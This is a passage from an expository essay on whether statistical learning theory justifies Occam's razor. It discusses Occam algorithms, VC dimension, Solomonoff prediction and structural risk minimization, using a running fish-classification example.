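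The similarity property is a very strong condition. Suppose some C hypotheses can match every target in Hₙ on any sample of m cases. C hypotheses produce at most C patterns of labels on any given m cases, so Hₙ produces at most C patterns too. If C is less than 2ᵐ, Hₙ can't shatter any set of m cases, so its capacity was already limited before Herrmann's method discarded any of its hypotheses.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that Herrmann's analysis leaves out essential parts of the original definition, most importantly the length of the target. Herrmann's limit on a hypothesis's length depends only on n and m, but the limit set by Blumer and colleagues also increases with the target's length. Their limit is never below that length, so the target is always among the permitted hypotheses. An Occam algorithm therefore doesn't need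 a similarity property, while a method that searches some other small set needs either that property or prior knowledge about the target.

Their second objection is that there may be no most complex hypotheses. Adding useless steps makes any program longer, so each hypothesis has infinitely many descriptions. Using only the shortest description of each hypothesis would fix this, but finding the shortest one can be computationally intractable. Blumer and colleagues also didn't group hypotheses by the length of the cases, so their class has no upper limit on complexity.

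Keinath-Esmail and Louis also try to repair the Anti-Occam method by guaranteeing that it includes the target. Suppose we know the target's minimum length and allow every longer hypothesis. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible cases and 2 to the power of a million hypotheses. Excluding the short ones hardly reduces this number. For a risk of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, the counting bound would require about 14.5 million examples, many more than the number of possible cases.

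In a later comment, Shalizi sympathizes with much of this reply but doubts that it is fair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. They seem to Shalizi well defined but dependent on the choice of representation, as the original Occam algorithms are too. This seems right, because once we fix a code that gives each hypothesis a single description, each Hₙ has longest members.

The objection about the target is stronger, but the original definition guarantees that the target is included by using a number that nobody knows. If the target takes a million bits, the counting bound for hypotheses of that length is about 13.9 million examples. A group that stops at 1,460 pictures still assumes that some short hypothesis fits.

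All these critics nevertheless agree that the theorem gives no reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more accurate. Keinath-Esmail and Louis even doubt that Blumer and colleagues meant it to give one. They regard the paper's remarks about the razor as "decorative prose" that readers in the field know not to take too seriously.

### Whether learning requires compression

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that compression is enough for learning, when it would be more interesting to show that learning requires compression.

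Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial result of this kind in 1990. It covers classes that are *closed under exception lists*, meaning that a hypothesis with finitely many corrections is still in the class. Decision trees and computer programs have this property, but half-planes don't, because a half-plane with one corrected point is no longer a half-plane.

Li, Tromp and Vitányi use a similar construction in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*. They treat a sample of m cases as the entire world, with every case equally probable, and run a learning method on cases drawn from it until the method finds a hypothesis with a risk of at most ε. This hypothesis mislabels at most εm cases in the sample, which they then correct one by one. If the method doesn't use chance, the cases it received and the corrections together determine the final hypothesis. As the sample grows, these cases and corrections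 make up a shrinking share of it, so their description eventually becomes much shorter than the list of labels.

Board and Pitt's version allowed hypotheses to be more complex when the user demanded more confidence, which the original definition did not. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) proves that the result holds without this allowance when complexity is measured by VC dimension.

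The result connects learning with compression more closely than Herrmann's criticism suggests. Whenever one of these classes has an efficient learning method, it also has an Occam algorithm. But as Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out, the result doesn't show that the Occam algorithm predicts better than the other method.

### Short in which language?

A hypothesis can also be short in one language and long in another. Sterkenburg notes that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language that makes it complex. For example, a programming language might have a one-word command for a particular winding border but require a long program for a straight line.

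Li and colleagues want a version of the theorem that doesn't depend on such accidents, so they measure hypotheses by Kolmogorov complexity. A program in one general-purpose language can be run in another with a translator, so the lengths of a hypothesis's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. This limit doesn't grow with the complexity of the hypothesis, but it can be large compared with the data. If a translator takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis of 100 bits in one language may need 1,100 in the other, and the bound rises from 1,460 pictures to about 15,300.

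Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't regard this dependence as a defect, because the choice of representation also affects what a computer can learn. Consider rules that label a case 1 if it meets every requirement on at least one of three lists. With 20 yes-or-no features there are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules, so about 1,380 examples are enough. But finding a rule of this form that fits the sample is believed to be intractable in general. The task becomes tractable if the method may instead write its hypothesis as a list of conditions that must all hold, each offering up to three alternatives.

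This is a good reason to choose a representation carefully, but it concerns computing time. It is not a reason to think that being short in the chosen language makes a hypothesis more accurate.

### What survives of the theorem

The theorem does not give a program a better guarantee for being shorter. Suppose a 50-bit program and a 5,000-bit program both label the group's 1,460 pictures correctly. If the group decided in advance to consider only programs of up to 100 bits, it has a guarantee for the shorter program. It would have the same guarantee for the longer program if it had instead decided in advance on an equally large set that contains it but not the shorter one. If one set contains both, the bound is the same for both.

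Length still has a practical advantage. Limiting length produces a small class without anyone listing its members, and the group can raise the limit step by step until some hypothesis fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think this makes length convenient when little is known about the target, and that any other whole-number measure with an obvious minimum could serve instead. But there must also be only finitely many hypotheses at each level of the measure. The number of 1s in a program has an obvious minimum of zero, but infinitely many strings contain no 1s, so limiting that number doesn't produce a small class.

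The LessWrong forum post *What is an anti-Occamian prior?* points out a related asymmetry in probabilities, which is that no prior can favour longer hypotheses without limit. If a 13-bit hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 per cent, at most 9,999 others can be at least as probable, so every hypothesis beyond some length must be less probable than this one. But that length could be a billion bits, and below it the prior can favour longer hypotheses as strongly as anyone likes. The limit exists because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and it would also hold for a list of hypotheses in random order.

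In practice, simple hypotheses often come in low-capacity classes. Most people agree that a straight line is simpler than a quadratic curve, and the class of straight lines has the lower capacity. Sterkenburg thinks that if such cases are common, they may help explain why preferring simple hypotheses seems to work. But he denies that they justify the preference, because the theory doesn't require a low-capacity class to consist of simple hypotheses.

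### Whether capacity measures simplicity

Capacity avoids the problem of language because it depends only on which labels the hypotheses give. Rewriting every hypothesis in a new language leaves the VC dimension unchanged. But Domingos denied that VC dimension measures simplicity, because it can give a different result from the usual practice of counting adjustable numbers, or *parameters*.

The standard example uses sine curves. Let the relative size x of the main object be the only feature, and label a picture 1 if sin(αx) is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis has one parameter, α, just as the threshold rule "sea bass if the size is at least a" has one parameter, a. The threshold class has VC dimension 1, but the sine class has infinite VC dimension.

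To see why, take pictures with sizes 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. We can give them any labels we like by choosing the right α. To find it, we start with 1, add 10 if the first picture should have label 0, 100 if the second should, 1,000 if the third should, and so on, then multiply the total by π. For the labels 1, 0, 1, this gives α = 101π. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive, as required.

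The same recipe works for any number of such pictures, so the class shatters at least one set of each size, which is all that infinite VC dimension requires. It can't shatter every set. For example, no sine curve gives the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 to pictures with sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Sterkenburg reports that Vapnik took Occam's razor to recommend the explanation with the fewest features or free parameters. Since learning theory doesn't support this, Vapnik called the razor "misleading" and suggested that statistical inference should perhaps discard it.

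Vapnik preferred to compare capacity with Karl Popper's idea of *falsifiability*, the degree to which possible observations could refute a theory. Half-planes can't produce every pattern of labels on four points, so four noise-free observations can show that no half-plane is correct. If a class shatters a set of points, no labels on those points can refute the class. Popper equated simplicity with falsifiability and associated both with having few parameters. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argue that VC dimension is a better measure of falsifiability, but they seem reluctant to call it a measure of simplicity.

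Sterkenburg replies that our intuitions about simplicity conflict. The sine class is simple to write down, but complex in that it can fit so many possible data sets. He claims that VC dimension is a plausible and robust measure of simplicity for classes, though not the only one. If learning theory justifies a preference for low capacity, he thinks it is reasonable to call this a preference for simplicity.

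The dispute is partly about words. Vapnik rejects parameter counting, and Sterkenburg doesn't defend it. Both accept that capacity matters for learning. But telling people that learning theory supports simplicity may lead them to choose formulas with few parameters, which would count in favour of the sine class. Harman and Kulkarni's caution avoids this misunderstanding.

Language-dependence can also reappear when someone redescribes the cases themselves, as Sterkenburg notes, citing the philosopher Daniel Steel. Suppose each picture also records its date, and "flipped size" equals ordinary size until the end of September and 1 minus ordinary size from October on. Thresholds on ordinary size and thresholds on flipped size both have VC dimension 1. The two classes fit a summer sample equally well, but in October their thresholds label small and large fish in opposite ways.

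This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, and capacity doesn't solve it. A sample that covers the whole year could show which class is better. Until the group has such a sample, it has to rely on what it knows about fish.

### Solomonoff prediction

The weighted average over all computable predictors, mentioned earlier, comes from a theory Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The average gives short programs more weight, so some supporters of the theory believe it justifies Occam's razor.

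Start with a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and supply its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with the sequence x. The probability that the next entry is T, given x so far, is then

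M(xT) / M(x).

If some programs stop producing output, the probabilities for T and N add up to less than 1, but this doesn't affect what follows.

Suppose a program of L bits generates the actual sequence. That program alone contributes 2⁻ᴸ to M(x), so M(x) never falls below 2⁻ᴸ. M(x) is also no larger than the product of the probabilities the method gave to the entries of x. Each time the method gives the actual entry a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half. This can therefore happen at most L times. If a 100-bit program generates the oatmeal sequence, the method gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 100 mornings, even if the sequence goes on forever.

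Solomonoff also proved a bound for sequences that involve chance. Suppose a program of L bits computes the true probability of each entry given the earlier ones. Then the expected sum of the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most L × (ln 2) / 2. For a 100-bit program, this bound is about 35.

Both bounds are better for shorter programs, but program length depends on the choice of universal machine. We can build a second machine from an ordinary universal machine by having it first read a single bit. If the bit is 0, the second machine prints T ten times and then N forever. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but on it "ten tasty mornings, then never again" has a one-bit program with weight 1/2. After ten tasty mornings, N therefore has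 a probability of more than 1/2 on the eleventh.

If the eleventh bowl is tasty, that program is ruled out and the two machines agree from then on. This illustrates the usual defence, that the choice of machine makes little difference in the long run. A translator of fixed length again connects any two universal machines, so changing machines increases the bounds by only a fixed amount. But we can build a similar machine for a sequence of any finite length, so the theory by itself doesn't determine what anyone should predict next.

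In 2016, Sterkenburg examined the argument that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. Solomonoff's method favours sequences with short programs and will probably converge on the truth for every computable source, and the argument concludes from this that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg restated the theory in Bayesian terms and found that the conclusion doesn't follow. The method is a Bayesian average over a very large model that includes every computable source, and such an average learns any source in its model with positive prior weight. If we rearranged the weights so that some long programs received more than some short ones, the method would still learn every computable source, although it would learn some more slowly and others faster.

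The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the source is computable, which Sterkenburg calls an assumption of *effectiveness*. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe it as a hidden inductive assumption that undermines the claim to have justified the razor. It is much weaker than the assumption that sea bass have a straight border, and many people would readily accept it. But it is still an assumption about the source, so the guarantee is relative to a model, like the guarantee for pragmatic Bayesian learning with a smaller set of rules.

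In 2023, the philosopher Sven Neth raised a further problem with how defenders of the theory answer two standard objections. The first objection is that predictions depend on the choice of machine, and defenders reply that different versions eventually agree. The second is that no computer can calculate M, and they reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies are incompatible because the approximations do not always come to agree with each other.

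Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable approximation keeps failing on some computable sequence. Another approximation could include a program for that sequence from the start and learn it quickly, so the two would keep disagreeing however much data arrived. Someone who has to make actual predictions must choose one of the computable approximations, and more data can fail to remove the effect of that choice.

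## Trading fit against simplicity during learning

The core argument recommends a class of low capacity, but the conservation group has to pick that class before it sees the data. In the earlier table, half-planes did best with 200 pictures and borders of degree 10 did best with 10,000. The group couldn't have worked out beforehand which class would do best, because that depends on how good the best hypothesis in each class is.

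*Structural risk minimization* (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis described in 1974, uses the sample to help make this choice. The user divides a very large class into subclasses, and the method can select a hypothesis from a simpler subclass even if it makes more mistakes on the sample. Engineers call such a penalty on complexity *regularization*. In the sequel to the paper on the core argument, Sterkenburg uses SRM to defend a second simplicity norm, "trade fit for simplicity". The sequel is still a preprint, and Sterkenburg labels the June 2026 version preliminary.

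### Dividing the class and setting the penalty

The class of all polynomial borders has infinite VC dimension, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) has no guarantee for it. But we can divide it into subclasses H₁, H₂, H₃, ..., where Hₙ contains the borders of degree n or less. Each subclass has a finite VC dimension (3, 6, 10 and so on). The whole collection is called the *superclass*.

The group then gives each subclass a weight w(n), and the weights must add up to at most 1. It could use 1/2 for straight borders, 1/4 for quadratic ones, 1/8 for cubic ones, and so on.

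Next, the group decides what probability δ of an unrepresentative sample it will tolerate, and gives each subclass the share w(n)δ. Let εₙ(m, w(n)δ) be the error term of Hₙ for m cases and this share. By uniform convergence, the probability that any hypothesis in Hₙ has a gap between empirical error and true risk larger than this term is at most w(n)δ. The probability that this happens in at least one subclass is no more than the sum of the shares:

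w(1)δ + w(2)δ + w(3)δ + … ≤ δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every n and every h in Hₙ at once that

|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ εₙ(m, w(n)δ).

This is the *generalized uniform convergence* bound. If dₙ is the VC dimension of Hₙ, the quantitative version of the fundamental theorem turns the right-hand side into

pen(n) = C × √( (dₙ + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

SRM returns the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical error and penalty. A hypothesis that belongs to several subclasses gets the lowest of their penalties. The table uses invented empirical errors, with C = 1/2 and δ = 0.05.

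| Border | Error, 200 pictures | Penalty | Sum | Error, 10,000 pictures | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.13 | 0.091 | 0.221 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.153 |
| Quadratic | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.234 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.146 |
| Degree 10 | 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.318 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.094 |

With 200 pictures, SRM returns the straight border, although the degree-10 border makes only two mistakes. With 10,000, it returns the degree-10 border.

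The list of subclasses is infinite, but SRM only has to search a finite part of it. Some half-plane always labels at least half of the sample correctly, because the group can put the line outside the square and give every picture the more common label. With 200 pictures, the lowest sum of error and penalty is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.091, and from degree 22 on the penalty alone exceeds this.

The usual razor applies when two hypotheses fit the data equally well. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) points out that exact ties almost never occur. SRM is more useful because it also specifies how much worse the simpler hypothesis can fit and still be chosen. In the table, SRM selects a quadratic border only if it makes at least five fewer mistakes on the 200 pictures than the best straight one. Someone has to choose the value of C to use SRM, and Sterkenburg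 notes that engineers often have only loose upper bounds on the VC dimensions.

### Three guarantees

SRM's guarantees vary in strength. Some differ in what the required sample size may depend on, as the table shows. Here h is any hypothesis in the class that the method has to match to within ε.

| Guarantee | The required sample size may depend on |
|---|---|
| Learnability | ε and δ |
| Nonuniform learnability | ε, δ and h |
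| Consistency | ε, δ, h and the source D |

*Consistency* means that, on every source, the method eventually does nearly as well as any hypothesis in the class. *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (2016) proves a strong form of it for SRM, provided that the best risks in the subclasses approach the lowest risk that any rule could achieve. Polynomial borders in the square meet this condition, but infinite VC dimension does not guarantee it. If the group used polynomials in size and ignored brightness, the superclass would have infinite VC dimension but could not approximate a border that depends on brightness.

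Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David think consistency is too weak to be very useful, because a method that only memorizes can have it. Suppose the software rounds size and brightness so that there are a million possible pictures, all equally common. The memorizing method gives each picture in its data the label that appeared with it most often, and labels every other picture "something else". After 10,000 examples, 99 per cent of the possible pictures are still missing from its data. After three million, about 5 per cent are missing, and this share keeps shrinking as examples are added.

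The same happens on any countable set of cases, since finitely many of them always make up nearly all of the probability. The memorizing method becomes accurate without ever generalizing from one case to another. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take, because a source can spread its probability over any number of cases. On the full square, where exact matches practically never occur, the method is not consistent.

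*Nonuniform learnability* removes the dependence on the source. According to NTUA's lecture slides *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018), the only real difference from ordinary learnability is that the sample size may vary with h. With the penalties above, matching the best straight border to within 0.1 takes about 670 pictures at 95 per cent confidence. Matching the best border of degree 10 takes about 7,600, and degree 100 takes about 520,000. These numbers hold for every source, but the group doesn't know which degree it needs. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David regard ordinary learnability as the only useful definition for someone deciding how much data to collect.

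A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of subclasses with finite VC dimension. SRM can learn any such union, and the LessWrong post *Understanding Machine Learning III* sketches why the condition is also necessary. Given a method that nonuniformly learns the class, let Hₙ be the set of hypotheses that it can match to within 1/8, with a failure probability of at most 1/8, from n cases. Every hypothesis belongs to some Hₙ. Each Hₙ has finite VC dimension, because otherwise the no-free-lunch argument would give a source on which the method fails with probability above 1/8. So if any method achieves 1/8 for both numbers on a class, SRM can achieve any accuracy and confidence on it.

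In the June 2026 version, Sterkenburg adds a theorem that ERM does not nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. An example with label noise shows why. For any sample size m, such a class shatters some set of 2m points, meaning that it can produce every pattern of labels on them. If these points are equally probable and each label agrees with a fixed hypothesis h with probability 3/4, ERM copies the labels in the sample, including the wrong ones. Its expected risk is nearly 0.05 above that of h, however large m is.

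The third guarantee concerns a sample of a given size. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that SRM returns, from subclass n̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + pen(n̂).

The group can calculate the right-hand side. On the same samples, by the reasoning used for ERM, it holds for every subclass n that

L_D(ĥ) ≤ min_h∈Hₙ L_D(h) + 2 pen(n).

Statisticians call this an *oracle bound*, because only an oracle could know which subclass makes the right-hand side smallest. In the river example, suppose the best straight border has a risk of 0.14 and the best border of degree 10 has a risk of 0.05. With 200 pictures, the bound is lowest for straight borders, at 0.32, and with 10,000 it is lowest for borders of degree 10, at 0.14. SRM satisfies the lowest bound in both cases without advance information about which subclass gives it. Sterkenburg regards these two bounds for a fixed sample size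 as the best justification for SRM.

### Whether the preference assumes a simple truth

The oracle bound is tightest when a subclass with a small penalty contains a good hypothesis. But the user decides which hypotheses go into which subclass, so SRM's preference for simplicity seems to help only if the truth is simple by the user's standard. An argument from the guarantees to Occam's razor would then be circular, because it would have to assume that the domain is simple.

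The analysis by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seems to confirm this. They compare a simple family of hypotheses with a complex one, neither of which contains the other. In the "simple world", a member of the simple family generates the data, with some noise, and in the "complex world", a member of the complex family does. They ask how much data a method needs to guarantee that it picks a hypothesis from the correct family.

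Let s and c be the error terms of the simple and the complex family, and let Δ be the difference between the lowest risks in the two families. ERM compares the two families' lowest empirical errors. Each can differ from its family's lowest risk by up to that family's error term, so ERM is sure to pick the correct family if s + c < Δ. SRM adds s to the simple family's error and c to the complex family's error before comparing them. In the simple world, the simple family's sum is at most its lowest risk plus 2s, and the complex family's sum is at least its lowest risk, so SRM is sure to pick the simple family if 2s < Δ. In the complex world, the same reasoning gives the condition 2c < Δ. Since s is smaller than c, SRM has a better guarantee than ERM in the simple world and a worse one in the complex world.

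Suppose the families have VC dimensions 10 and 90, and Δ is 0.1. If we use the square-root formula with C = 1 and split δ = 0.05 equally, ERM needs about 17,900 cases in either world. SRM needs about 5,500 in the simple world and about 37,500 in the complex one.

As Sterkenburg notes, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that regularization sometimes "provably slows down" learning. They compare amounts of data that are sufficient, and a method may need much less, as they acknowledge. Their standard of success also differs from low true risk. If the true border has degree 10 and the group has 200 pictures, a straight border comes from the wrong family but may still make fewer mistakes than any border of degree 10 that the group could find. Their result is about nonnested families, so it doesn't apply directly to polynomials of increasing degree. Still, it shows that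 the order of the subclasses can suit a problem well or badly.

John Norton makes a more general version of the charge in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), which bases every induction on local facts. He argues that an appeal to simplicity stands in for background facts that would take longer to state. Suppose we find one line of bird tracks on a beach, left foot, right foot, left foot. We infer that one bird made it, and we might say that this is simpler than two one-legged birds hopping in step. Further on, hundreds of tracks cross each other. A single bird would be the simplest explanation, but we infer a flock. In both cases we rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

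Norton finds the same pattern in fitting curves to data. Astronomers who sight a new comet start with ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, rather than with a straight line and then higher polynomials, because the theory of gravitation implies that a body moving around the sun follows one of those three curves. The scale of measurement matters too. In one of Norton's examples, the true relation is y = x, but someone records the arcsine of x instead of x. On the new scale the true curve is a sine wave, which no polynomial of finite degree matches exactly. The best polynomials up to degree four fit the data well but are badly wrong outside its range.

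The same could happen in the river if the camera's software reported the logarithm of brightness. A straight border would become curved, and the subclasses based on degree would no longer put it first. On Norton's view, ordering borders by degree makes sense only if facts about fish and cameras make low degrees likely on the chosen scale.

Norton sets aside two uses of simplicity that he considers merely pragmatic, since neither requires simple hypotheses to be more likely to be true. The first is using a simple formula to summarize past observations compactly. The second is investigating simple hypotheses first, which is sensible because they are easier to handle and new data will refute them sooner if they are wrong.

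### Large gains and small losses

Sterkenburg replies that SRM can be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't believe that the truth is simple. The reply adapts an idea called *luckiness*, which Grünwald and Steven de Rooij developed for choosing hypotheses by how well they compress data. If an early subclass contains a good hypothesis, the group is lucky and gets a much stronger guarantee than ERM would give on the superclass. If not, the guarantee is only slightly weaker.

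Suppose there are 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, each with weight 1/100. The last contains all the others, so it is the superclass. With 10,000 pictures, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, ERM on the superclass has an error term of √((100 + 3.0)/10,000), or 0.101. SRM's term for subclass n is √((n + 4.6 + 3.0)/10,000), where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100.

| Earliest subclass with the best hypothesis | SRM's error term | ERM's error term |
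|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| 75 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.101 |

SRM's term is smaller than the other method's if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 subclasses. In the worst case, SRM's term is larger by about 0.002. For both methods, the guarantee relative to the best hypothesis uses twice the method's term.

Sterkenburg also gives a smaller example, with straight and quadratic borders, and concedes that the benefit there doesn't look significant. The preprint gives the VC dimensions of these classes as 4 and 5, but the correct values are 3 and 6. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues mention the general rule that the VC dimension of a linear family equals its number of parameters, and that polynomials become linear if we treat powers of the features as extra features. A straight border has three coefficients, and a general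 quadratic border in the plane has six.

The correction helps Sterkenburg's argument. With 2,000 pictures and the preprint's values, SRM lowers the error term by 0.001 in the lucky case and raises it by 0.003 in the unlucky one, which looks like a bad exchange. With the correct values, SRM lowers the term by 0.009 in the lucky case and still raises it by only about 0.003 in the unlucky one.

Luckiness alone is not a complete defence of SRM. The group uses SRM because the superclass is too rich for ERM to have a useful guarantee, so a guarantee almost as good as ERM's is of little use in the unlucky case. Sterkenburg therefore adds the bound that the group can calculate from its sample. If SRM returns a hypothesis from an early subclass, its empirical error is close to its true risk, so the group has reason to use the hypothesis if the error is low and to "go back to the drawing board" if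 it is high. If the hypothesis comes from a late subclass, the group at least knows that its order was probably a poor match for the problem, and Sterkenburg again advises it to start over.

A high error is even more informative than Sterkenburg suggests. Suppose SRM returns a hypothesis from subclass 10 with an empirical error of 0.35. Its penalty is 0.042, so the sum is 0.392, and no other hypothesis has a lower sum. On a representative sample, the true risk of any hypothesis in subclass n is then at least 0.392 − 2 pen(n). For subclass 100 this bound is about 0.18, so the group has learned that none of its hypotheses, simple or complex, mislabels fewer than about 18 per cent of pictures.

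The advice about late subclasses is less convincing. Suppose SRM returns a hypothesis from subclass 90 with an empirical error of 0.02. The penalty is 0.099, so the true risk is probably below 0.12, which may be good enough for counting fish. SRM is supposed to choose a late subclass when the border is complex and there is plenty of data.

### How much the bounds can show

Sterkenburg's reply compares upper bounds, the same weakness Sterkenburg found in the work of Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues. The actual loss in the unlucky case can be much larger than 0.002.

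Suppose the labels contain no noise, the only perfect border is in subclass 100, and the best hypothesis in subclass 1 mislabels 7 per cent of the 10,000 pictures. Suppose also that no hypothesis in the subclasses in between does better. The hypothesis from subclass 1 has a sum of 0.07 + 0.029 = 0.099, and the perfect border has a sum of 0 + 0.104 = 0.104. SRM therefore returns the hypothesis from subclass 1, with a true risk of around 0.07. ERM on the superclass finds a border that fits the whole sample. Its true risk may well be nearer 0.01, because learning without noise usually takes far less data than the general bound implies.

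Both results are within the bounds and the table is correct, but it compares the guarantees, and "little to lose" is true only of those. Someone who cares about the worst source for each method has a good reason to accept Sterkenburg's exchange, but suspecting that the labels are nearly free of noise is a good reason to refuse it. This suspicion is a background fact of the kind Norton has in mind.

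### Simplicity or any order fixed in advance

The luckiness argument also works for orders that have nothing to do with simple borders. The group could make subclass 1 a set of the most winding borders in the superclass, as long as the set has VC dimension 1. If it then builds up the other subclasses with dimensions 2, 3 and so on, every number in the table stays the same. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory can't recommend one division over another. So SRM gives no general reason to prefer a straight border to a quadratic one that fits equally well, because the preference depends on which subclasses the user has put them in.

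Weights make the point even more clearly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a version of SRM in which every subclass contains a single hypothesis. The preprint gives these subclasses VC dimension 1, but the correct value is 0. This slip is harmless, since the dimension is the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison. Only the weights are left, and by Hoeffding's inequality the penalty is

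√( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Suppose the superclass has a million hypotheses and the group has 10,000 pictures. With equal weights, every hypothesis has a penalty of 0.030, and SRM is the same as ERM. If the group instead gives half of the total weight to one favourite and divides the other half among the rest, the favourite's penalty falls to 0.015, while the others' penalties rise by less than 0.001. The group makes the same trade, accepting a small loss for a large possible gain, even if the favourite is the most crooked border in the class.

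A common choice is to base the weights on *description length*, giving a hypothesis described in b bits the weight 2⁻ᵇ. With 10,000 pictures, the penalty is then 0.030 for a 20-bit hypothesis and 0.187 for a 1,000-bit one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce this as a formal justification of Occam's razor, but they soon qualify it. The lengths depend on the description language, and they conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires only that the user choose the language before seeing the sample.

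Sterkenburg answers that one-member subclasses are a special case, in which the user has made all the capacities equal. Usually the subclasses are nested and grow in capacity, and then the capacities do affect the penalty. *Measure Theoretic Approach to Nonuniform Learnability* (2020) gives a bound in which the capacities matter far more than the weights. Subclass n can have 2 to the power 2ⁿ hypotheses, the number of ways to label all cases with n yes-or-no features. For n = 10, the size of the subclass contributes about 710 to the sum under the square root, and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ contributes about 7.

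Weights can cancel the preference for low capacity, though. In the example with 100 nested subclasses, the group could make each subclass's weight about 2.7 times the one before. All the penalties would then be equal, at just under 0.102, and SRM would again be the same as ERM. But no weights could reverse the preference. Every hypothesis in subclass 1 is also in subclass 100, and it gets the lower of the two penalties, so it never has a higher penalty than the hypotheses that are only in subclass 100. And since no weight can exceed 1, the penalty for a class with VC dimension 100 can't fall below ERM's 0.101.

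So capacity matters whatever weights the user chooses. A strong guarantee is possible only for a small part of a rich superclass, and the user has to choose that part in advance. This supports a preference for small sets of hypotheses, which is a preference for simplicity if we call low capacity simplicity, as Sterkenburg does. But Norton's question remains open, because only knowledge of the domain can give the group a reason to expect that the set it favours contains a good border.

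### The subfamily problem

In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a related problem about the Akaike Information Criterion, which also adds a penalty to the error. In SRM, the problem is a version of the earlier trick of declaring a one-member class after seeing the sample. The group writes down a very winding border that labels all 200 pictures correctly, then imagines a list of subclasses, one of which contains only this border. That subclass has a low penalty, so SRM with this list would return the winding border. If a suitable list can always make a perfect fit look simple, the advice to trade fit for simplicity seems empty.

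Sterkenburg again replies that the guarantee applies only to what the user fixes before sampling. Suppose the group followed this rule and even knew in advance where the 200 pictures would fall in the square, though not their labels. To be sure of having a border that fits perfectly, it would need one for each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labelings. With equal weights, each border would have a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The square-root formula with C = 1 then gives a penalty of 0.84, so the perfect fit would be worthless. The winding border seems to get a small penalty only because the group, choosing it after the fact, left out all the other borders it would have needed.

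### Starting again with the same pictures

This limits what the group can do when it revises its hypotheses. The warning that its hypotheses are poor is still valid, because it concerns the original list. But, as with ERM, the bound doesn't cover new subclasses that the group designs after studying the same pictures. In the extreme case, the new list is the one in the subfamily problem.

One way to keep the guarantee is for the group to write down a second list before it sees any data and give each list half of the total weight. The two lists then amount to one long list, and the penalties rise only slightly. In the example with 100 subclasses and 10,000 pictures, the penalty for subclass 25 rises from 0.057 to 0.058. But because the group writes the second list in advance, it can't base that list on what went wrong the first time.

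The other way is to save some pictures for the second attempt. If the group uses 5,000 pictures for each attempt and allows each a failure probability of 0.025, it can design the second list however it likes after seeing the first 5,000. The penalty for subclass 25 is then 0.082 in both attempts. Sterkenburg's argument relies on the option of starting over, so any comparison with ERM should include this larger penalty.

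### Whether the penalty is necessary

In the June 2026 version, Sterkenburg argues from two premises. The first is that, for a complex class, a learner can have SRM's guarantees only by trading fit for simplicity. The second is that learners should aim for these guarantees. Sterkenburg concedes that the theorems don't fully establish the first premise. They rule out ERM, but another method might have similar guarantees without making this trade. Sterkenburg finds such a method hard to imagine, except possibly cross-validation, whose theory is less well understood.

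Plain validation with held-back pictures already seems to be such a method, at least for a finite list of subclasses. With 10,000 pictures, the group can use half to run ERM on each of the 100 subclasses and the other half to choose among the results. By the earlier bound for validation, the expected risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most 0.021 above the lowest expected risk among the 100 candidates. This is a kind of oracle bound, since the group doesn't know which candidate is best. With 95 per cent confidence, the held-back errors of all 100 hypotheses are within 0.029 of their true risks. This margin is the same for subclass 100 as for subclass 1 and doesn't depend on an unknown constant.

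Validation adds no penalty for capacity, so the premise is false if it means that the learner must calculate one. Sterkenburg suggests a weaker norm, that learners should proceed "as if" they were trading fit for simplicity. Validation tends to have this effect. With few pictures, ERM on a rich subclass usually overfits and its hypothesis does badly on the held-back pictures, so validation selects a simpler one. The group can get this result without measuring capacity, as long as it puts some low-capacity classes on its list before it looks at the held-back pictures.

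## Deep neural networks, where model and method are hard to separate

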